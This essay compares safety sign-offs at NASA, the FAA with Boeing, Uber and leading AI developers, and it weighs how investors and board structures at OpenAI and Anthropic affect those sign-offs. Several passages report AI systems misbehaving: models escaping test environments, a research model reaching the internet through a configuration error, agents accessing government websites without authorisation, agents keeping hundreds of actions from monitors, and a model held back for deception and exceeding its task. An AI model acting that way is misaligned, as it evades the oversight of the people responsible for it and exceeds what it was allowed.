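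NASA's programme-management rules also let people accept a decision, disagree but support it, or lodge a formal dissent. If someone dissents, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present them together to the next level of both management and technical authority. If the disagreement continues, it can go up to the NASA administrator. A programme manager may proceed at risk in the meantime, but must inform the level above. If a decision leaves a risk to human life, the technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it must consent.

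The system faced an early test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* that July because foam might still break away from parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both men put their objections on record but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin argued partly that, with the shuttles due to retire in 2010, a delay would squeeze the remaining flights together and create more schedule pressure later.

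*Discovery*'s safe return is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, since most risky launches succeed. But the procedure worked far better than it had in 1986. Griffin knew about the objections when he accepted the risk, gave his reasons publicly and had the authority to decide.

The shuttle's later safety record is also weak evidence that the reforms worked. After *Columbia*, NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. It had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and if nothing had improved on that rate, the probability of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been $(111/113)^{22}$, or about 68%.

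### Starliner

Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station, was a more revealing test. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) recounts that NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts in 2014 so that one company could fly if the other ran into trouble. In June 2024 Starliner took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move towards the station. The crew recovered four of them and docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March.

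NASA's independent investigation team drew on 66 interviews to examine the agency's decisions about Starliner. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports the team's finding that tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights, but NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. The investigators also found that in a five-year period before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026).

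NASA (2026) acknowledged that it had let its goal of having two crew providers influence engineering and operational decisions. Aerospace America reported that this goal at times overrode technical concerns. Yet a second provider was also a safety measure, and the astronauts had another way home only because SpaceX's capsule existed. This helps explain why NASA could be cautious about their return, since it is much easier to say no to a spacecraft when another is available than when refusing means having no mission at all.

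Accounts differ on who had the burden of proof during the summer of 2024. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA for demanding proof that returning the crew on Starliner would be safe (quoted in The Spokesman-Review). But some of the people investigators later interviewed felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe. Both accounts may be accurate, since the panel observed from outside while many of the interviewees took part in the daily arguments. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, later said that some people had been working to prove Starliner safe when they should have treated it as unfit to return the crew until they understood the failures. He told Ars Technica, in remarks Gizmodo reproduced, that the ambiguity lasted all summer.

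The formal dissent process could not settle this kind of disagreement. NASA officials said in August 2024 that there was no consensus on what to do with Starliner, and so nothing yet to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, said he was focused on preventing "organizational silence", even if that slowed things down, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). The decision to bring the capsule back empty was unanimous. But the process offered less protection to people who felt worn down before a decision. One interviewee compared opposing the programme's position to "pushing a rock uphill".

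The investigators finished their report in November 2025, before Isaacman took office, and he blamed NASA at least as much as Boeing. This makes his criticism of Boeing easier to trust, although he has flown on SpaceX's capsule twice. He wrote in his letter to staff that NASA's limited involvement in Starliner's development had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. A technical authority with its own budget can do little with its independence if the contractor has most of the information.

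NASA's safety panel still worries about this. Its 2025 report, as NASA acknowledged, listed technical authority, workforce, budgets and purchasing methods among the agency's main challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's warning that budget cuts would shrink the agency's staff to its smallest since 1960, while service contracts made it less clear who was accountable for safety.

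### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

In civil aviation, by contrast, the company under review employs and pays some of the regulator's reviewers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer run an authorised unit whose members check designs and aircraft against the regulations and sign on the FAA's behalf. This delegation has a long history and practical advantages. The FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of a modern airliner, and the company's engineers know the design best. Airliners also became very safe while the FAA relied on delegation.

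Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of the arrangement. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million for Southwest Airlines, a major customer, if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing therefore had a direct financial reason to make the differences from the previous 737 look small. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some Boeing employees authorized to act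 for the FAA knew about the test, but it found no evidence that they had told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39% reported potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a finding. But an international team of aviation regulators also reported signs of undue pressure in 2019, and linked them partly to conflicting priorities. An engineer who splits the week between developing and certifying aircraft can feel such a conflict even if no manager threatens them.

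Congress addressed both kinds of pressure in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law made it illegal for supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere with members of the authorised unit. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The law also gave the FAA a role in approving unit members, and limited its power to delegate decisions about new safety-critical features before it had checked the company's assumptions itself. Finally, it required an outside panel of experts to examine how the system was working.

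That panel reported in February 2024, after reviewing thousands of pages of documents and interviewing more than 250 people. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, which gave reviewers more independence and left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing still paid the reviewers, and managers could retaliate through salaries and through rankings that helped decide whom to furlough. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

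Pressure on the unit's members continued after the law passed, but this time the regulator found out and acted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The proposed fines also covered hundreds of other violations, yet they were small compared with the price of a single airliner.

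The FAA has also used its control over Boeing's schedule, stopping the company from increasing production after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 because workers had not refitted its bolts. That accident came from poor manufacturing, so it is weak evidence of whether the new certification rules would catch another design flaw like MCAS. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing employees issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, in alternate weeks.

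### Which remedies carry over to AI

Of these remedies, a recorded way for objections to reach senior officials has the best evidence. In 1986 the officials who could have stopped the launch did not know that the engineers had objected, whereas in 2006 Griffin knew about the objections. Control over waivers has a weaker record, because NASA's technical authorities did not stop the agency from launching Starliner with an unresolved thruster problem. Separate funding is harder to judge, because NASA introduced it along with several other changes and Boeing never introduced it.

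Separate budgets can also hide information. In 1985 Marshall ordered new booster casings to test changes to the joints, and paid for them with money directly from headquarters. Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, told the Rogers Commission that if the budget had passed through his office, he would have realised something was wrong. An AI company that gave its reviewers their own money would still need to make sure executives knew what the reviewers were spending it on.

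The comparison with AI is weakest where the reforms relied on agreed standards. NASA's engineers could say exactly which requirement a waiver would relax, and the FAA's delegates check aircraft against published regulations. AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, and experts disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous. Giving a reviewer control over exceptions achieves little if the rules are so vague that a company never needs an exception.

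AI developers also lack a certified baseline. Boeing got the MAX approved as a new version of an existing aircraft, so the FAA could concentrate on what had changed. This saved a great deal of work but made it easier to overlook MCAS. A new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways nobody intended, so a reviewer can infer less from the older model's safe record and has more to examine than an aircraft certifier checking a modification.

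AI safety reviewers usually have less time, too. The MAX took about five years to certify, while AI companies often release new models within months of each other. A dissent that has to pass through several levels of management may arrive after the release. But a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, which nobody could do with a shuttle after liftoff. It cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) it has published, or undo harm that has already occurred.

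NASA's consent rule is the hardest to apply to AI. Astronauts can ask about a risk and refuse to fly, but most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm will never have agreed to its release.

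## What does the record of AI companies show?

AI companies have sometimes shortened or bypassed safety reviews, or had none, and in 2026 two of them also stopped work at considerable expense. Only one of these cases, a fatal crash in 2018, led to an official finding by investigators who could demand documents. The others depend on company admissions, named witnesses or anonymous reports. A company that announces its own caution has an interest in being believed, so its account needs as much checking as a leak does.

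### Uber's missing safety manager

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

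Uber relied on a human operator to catch whatever the software missed, and the operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

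Uber had nobody whose job was to give a safety sign-off, so there was no reviewer to object when the company removed a safeguard. The NTSB's findings are strong evidence of this, but the evidence that a deadline contributed is weaker. Business Insider reported in November 2018, from internal emails and employees it did not name, that engineers had limited the car's sudden manoeuvres partly to give the new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride. In December, The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn them about frequent collisions and poorly trained operators.

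Uber said it regretted the crash and pointed to the changes it had made since. It stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, put a second person back in each car, left the Volvo's braking system on and set up a safety team.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major uses of OpenAI's models. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India. After the article appeared, it withdrew the denial and confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

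A named witness made the claim and the company later admitted it, so this is the best-supported example of a sponsor bypassing a review at a leading AI developer. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and wanted the model for its own product. It is less clear whether anyone at Microsoft bypassed the board deliberately. Search companies constantly run small experiments on their users, and a team used to this may not have realised that this one needed permission.

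In either case, the board had formal but not real authority. It had the right to approve the test, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it without asking. The board could have enforced its decision only by controlling access to the model. Approval afterwards was no substitute for approval beforehand, because people in India had already used the system.

### A week for GPT-4o, and days for later models

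OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, on a date its leaders had set in advance. In July the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet that date. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said the team had fitted the tests into a single week. This person thought that was enough time to complete them, but said the company was rethinking the process. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

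It is fairly secure that the tests were rushed. The witnesses are all anonymous, but they agree on this, and OpenAI did not dispute how long the tests took. Nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic danger or that a reviewer formally objected. If the account is right, the rush to meet the launch date weakened the review before anyone had to decide whether to overrule it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess new models instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Johannes Heidecke,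 then OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company had struck "a good balance".

Automation could justify much of the reduction, since software that runs tests five times faster gathers in one week the evidence that used to take five. But this works only for tests that a machine can run and score. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that experts find some dangers by exploring a model for a long time, and faster software helps less with that. A log of the hours that experts spent on each model would help show whether OpenAI had become more efficient or had just done less testing.

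### When a company changes its promise

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) took persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people's opinions, out of the company's safety framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle this risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These may be better tools, but the framework no longer required the Safety Advisory Group to consider persuasion before a release, so there would be no sign-off on that risk to override.

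Rule changes like this are a separate kind of case, because a reviewer can apply the new rule honestly and still approve something the old rule would have stopped. The most important example comes from Anthropic, which introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy matched more dangerous models with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them.

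Anthropic revised the policy several times. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company had originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a full definition of ASL-4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching the threshold, and these were still missing.

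The February 2026 revision went further. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

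Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. The argument is serious because a company that pauses alone may also lose the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer.

Karnofsky (2024) also makes a general case for revising early promises. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* compares them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they eventually resolve the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. It is more convincing for changes to the tests or thresholds,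 which improve as researchers learn, than for the February change. That change affected what Anthropic must do when its safeguards are inadequate, the part of the promise that costs money to keep.

One objection to the new condition is that it takes the decision away from safety reviewers. They can judge whether a model has become too capable for its safeguards, but the size of Anthropic's lead is a question about the market, which executives are better placed to answer or dispute. Another objection is that if every developer waits for its competitors, nobody stops. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, makes this objection to a later Anthropic pledge to slow down only if its rivals did too, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

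The change may also have weakened the commercial incentive Anthropic said it had to finish safety measures on time. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported the company's argument that its policy created this incentive, because late safeguards would delay new models and lose customers. The incentive is weaker if the company can go ahead without the safeguards. Still, no public evidence shows that an investor or customer asked for the revision, and competition is enough to explain it.

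### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Six months later, OpenAI slowed its model development after the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that its models could escape from test environments. It stopped training its latest release models by reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research but gives no figure. When OpenAI moved work into its new, more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which suggests that the pause was more than a change to the product schedule.

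The company's account uses "we" and doesn't identify the person or body that decided. The company's framework required some of the restrictions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. A reviewer's finding could therefore trigger a written requirement, although the chief executive still had the final say on whether the safeguards were sufficient. The two-week training pause also covered other models and went beyond the existing framework.

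Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report, describes how OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a board committee with formal power to delay releases over safety concerns. OpenAI's August announcements do not mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the pause in private, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

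Employees had another kind of leverage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of its safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the staff could withhold their work, which the company needed as much as money.

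Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause, provided it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The disagreement shows how much of the decision rested on each company's assessment of itself, but it isn't evidence that either company was more careful, since their models and safeguards differed.

OpenAI also introduced a smaller but more definite power to stop work. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and they do not have to wait for the chief executive to decide. But this power covers only individual tasks, and OpenAI has not said how often anyone has used it.

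In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI decided both when to stop and when it was safe to resume.

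Outside reviewers had found other problems in a pilot review earlier that year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

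### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest publicly known case to a safety team stopping a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult, which Jain described as a trade-off against staying within scope.

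*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont). The head of safety systems described the problem publicly, and the company did not release the model. The accounts don't cover whether Jain's team could have held the model back if the chief executive had disagreed, but under the published framework it could not have.

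The decision deprived OpenAI of a new product just before its annual developer conference. But the delay was easier to accept because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, much as having a second spacecraft made it easier for NASA to bring Starliner home empty. OpenAI was also under strong pressure to be cautious. It had just paused training and disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A release that went wrong that week could have done the company great harm.

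### Anthropic's delay before and after its listing

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It needed the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work.

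In the prospectus it filed in October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new frontier model. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. This was almost certainly the same delay that Anthropic announced after listing its shares on 19 November, so investors could have known about it before they bought.

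The prospectus also makes the delay more credible, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Tech Trenches, otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts for this reason that Anthropic probably did postpone something. It objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when training starts. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the delay.

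Anthropic has not published what it lost in the six weeks. Amodei called the six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the transfers took experienced people away from building new models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so many funds had to buy the shares anyway. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors rewarded caution, though it is some evidence that they don't always punish it.

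Anthropic kept selling new models in the meantime, releasing two on 9 November, ten days before the listing. On 30 November it said it had also paused the general release of newer advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unlike the delay in training, which protected against future risks, the hold on releases affected products that customers might otherwise have bought soon.

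No Anthropic reviewer is known to have demanded the delay, and the February revision had weakened the written commitment a reviewer could have invoked. The company paused part of its work even after giving up its strongest promise to pause, which counts against the view that the revision showed Anthropic would always put speed first. But without that promise, the next pause depends on management's judgement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. After the announcement, he wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when it sets the company back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Amodei said voluntary commitments were not enough and called for mandatory testing.

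### Why nobody can compute a rate

The known cases can't show how often AI companies overrule their safety reviewers. Overrides become public mainly through leaks or investigations, while vetoes, and voluntary holds like those of 2026, become public mainly when a company announces them. Different shares of the two kinds of cases become public, and nobody knows how large either share is.

Suppose that companies made $O$ overrides and reviewers secured $V$ holds, and that the public learned of a fraction $a$ of the overrides and $b$ of the holds. The public record would then contain about

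$$aO \text{ overrides and } bV \text{ holds}$$

If the public record contained six safety sign-offs that were overridden and six that held, it wouldn't show which outcome was more common, because the public may hear about one more often than the other. If the public heard about 10% of the overrides and 60% of the holds, there would have been 60 overrides and 10 holds. If the percentages were reversed, there would have been 10 overrides and 60 holds.

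Overrides could easily stay hidden, because employees often sign confidentiality agreements and a reviewer may not know that management has ignored an objection. Microsoft's first response to the India story shows how this could happen. Without a named witness and a newspaper, there might have been no public record of the test.

It is just as plausible that reviewers stop models without the public knowing. A reviewer may warn developers months ahead that a model will fail review, and they may fix or abandon it before anyone outside has heard of it. The company has little reason to announce that it cancelled a product nobody expected. Even when the public knows about a hold, it may not know how much the delay set the company back. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, but Amodei did not say until October that this had probably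 used up much of a several-month lead.

The record also makes some companies look worse because more people talk about them. Most of the cases here involve OpenAI, which has many former employees willing to speak to reporters and publishes more about its decisions than some competitors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published no safety tests with its v3.2 model in 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company may have run tests without disclosing them, and that outsiders can't tell. If it ran none, it would look faultless in a count of overrides because there was no reviewer's objection to override.

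In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous...* also relays the companies' replies. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. The interviews are good evidence that some employees distrusted the process, but because their fears were about future decisions, they don't show that a safety sign-off was overridden.

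To know what share of reviewers' objections a company overrides, we would need the total number of objections as well as a complete list of overrides. A company that overrode two of three objections has a very different record from one that overrode two of fifty. No major AI developer publishes the total number of objections.

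## Can investors overrule the boards meant to protect safety decisions?

Investors can force a board to back down without outvoting it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but within five days they had agreed to take him back, and most of them had given up their seats. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that investors don't elect now chooses most or all of the directors. This protects the boards from a hostile shareholder vote, but the companies still depend on outsiders for money and computing power, and on employees who own shares.

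### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity and in 2019 created a for-profit company to raise money. The charity's board controlled that company and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

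The directors did not say they were blocking a release, and no reviewer's objection to a launch was at stake that weekend, so the episode is better evidence about boards and investors in general than about safety sign-offs. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown in trust rather than from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety oversight was still part of the dispute. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told directors that the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft, had approved three new GPT-4 features when it had approved only one.

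On the Monday after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new research lab. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came. Many employees also stood to lose money if Altman did not return, because his dismissal had put an imminent sale of their shares in doubt. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

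Microsoft also had leverage over OpenAI that it didn't have to use. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the promised money, much of it due as computing time. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

Nobody had overruled the directors in the legal sense. They could have held out and let the company collapse, but the employees would probably have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, where the charity had no authority. The employees may have been bluffing, since Business Insider later reported that many didn't want to work for Microsoft. But the directors couldn't be sure, and they would have lost the company if they had guessed wrong.

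Another explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without warning important parties. A detailed explanation might have won over some of the staff, and this one case can't show how a well-argued safety decision would have fared. But Microsoft would still have controlled the computers even if the board had argued its case well.

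### Funding that depended on a new structure

Investors later used the terms of their funding to press OpenAI to change its structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and the press reported that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not become a for-profit free of the charity's control within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, set an earlier deadline. It agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year.

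Under OpenAI's original plan, the charity would have given up control. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the charity would stay in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

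OpenAI's investors got ordinary shares without the old cap on their profits, but the charity kept its power over the board. SoftBank could threaten to withhold $20 billion, but this gave it no leverage over the attorneys general. Its condition for the money did not concern any particular safety decision. Even so, a funder that helps decide who will control the company can affect every later release without having to argue about any of them.

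### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation. When the restructuring closed, it owned about 26% of OpenAI Group, and Microsoft owned about 27%. The Foundation has special rights to appoint and remove all of the Group's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

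OpenAI also made commitments to the two attorneys general. The most important for safety sign-offs concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which is now a committee of the Foundation. It can require extra safeguards and can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

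The committee originally included Altman, who left it in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it at the time of the restructuring. He sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, though he had the right to observe the Group board's meetings. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more Foundation director would not sit on the Group's board, and that it would tell Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

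On paper, this committee comes closer to a veto than anything in OpenAI's ordinary release process, where the internal safety panel only advises. Its weakness is that nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board when the restructuring closed. If the committee blocked a valuable product, it would need support from largely the same people who oversaw the business.

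As far as is publicly known, the committee has not stopped a release or ordered any of the 2026 pauses, though managers may have fixed models they expected it to reject.

### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of share

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but a trust chooses most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes five classes of shares.

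| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
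| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The founders control the general vote, which fills the other three seats. According to the prospectus, buyers of ordinary shares cannot change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

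Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company set up the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual independence rules. The notice lets her object to a new trustee but not block the appointment.

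The trust cannot stop a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It can replace the directors it elects, and those directors can overrule or dismiss him if they have a majority. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, it said that trustees also advise the board and executives on critical decisions.

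The trustees can give good advice only if they have good information. In October 2026 the other three trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Experienced trustees may still be good at recognising a conflict of interest. But if they depend on management to tell them how dangerous a model is, they will not know when they need to use their formal authority to choose directors. The board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

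Anthropic added the founders' share after the first draft of its prospectus, according to a comparison of the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve it. New investors did not seem to mind, since they ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

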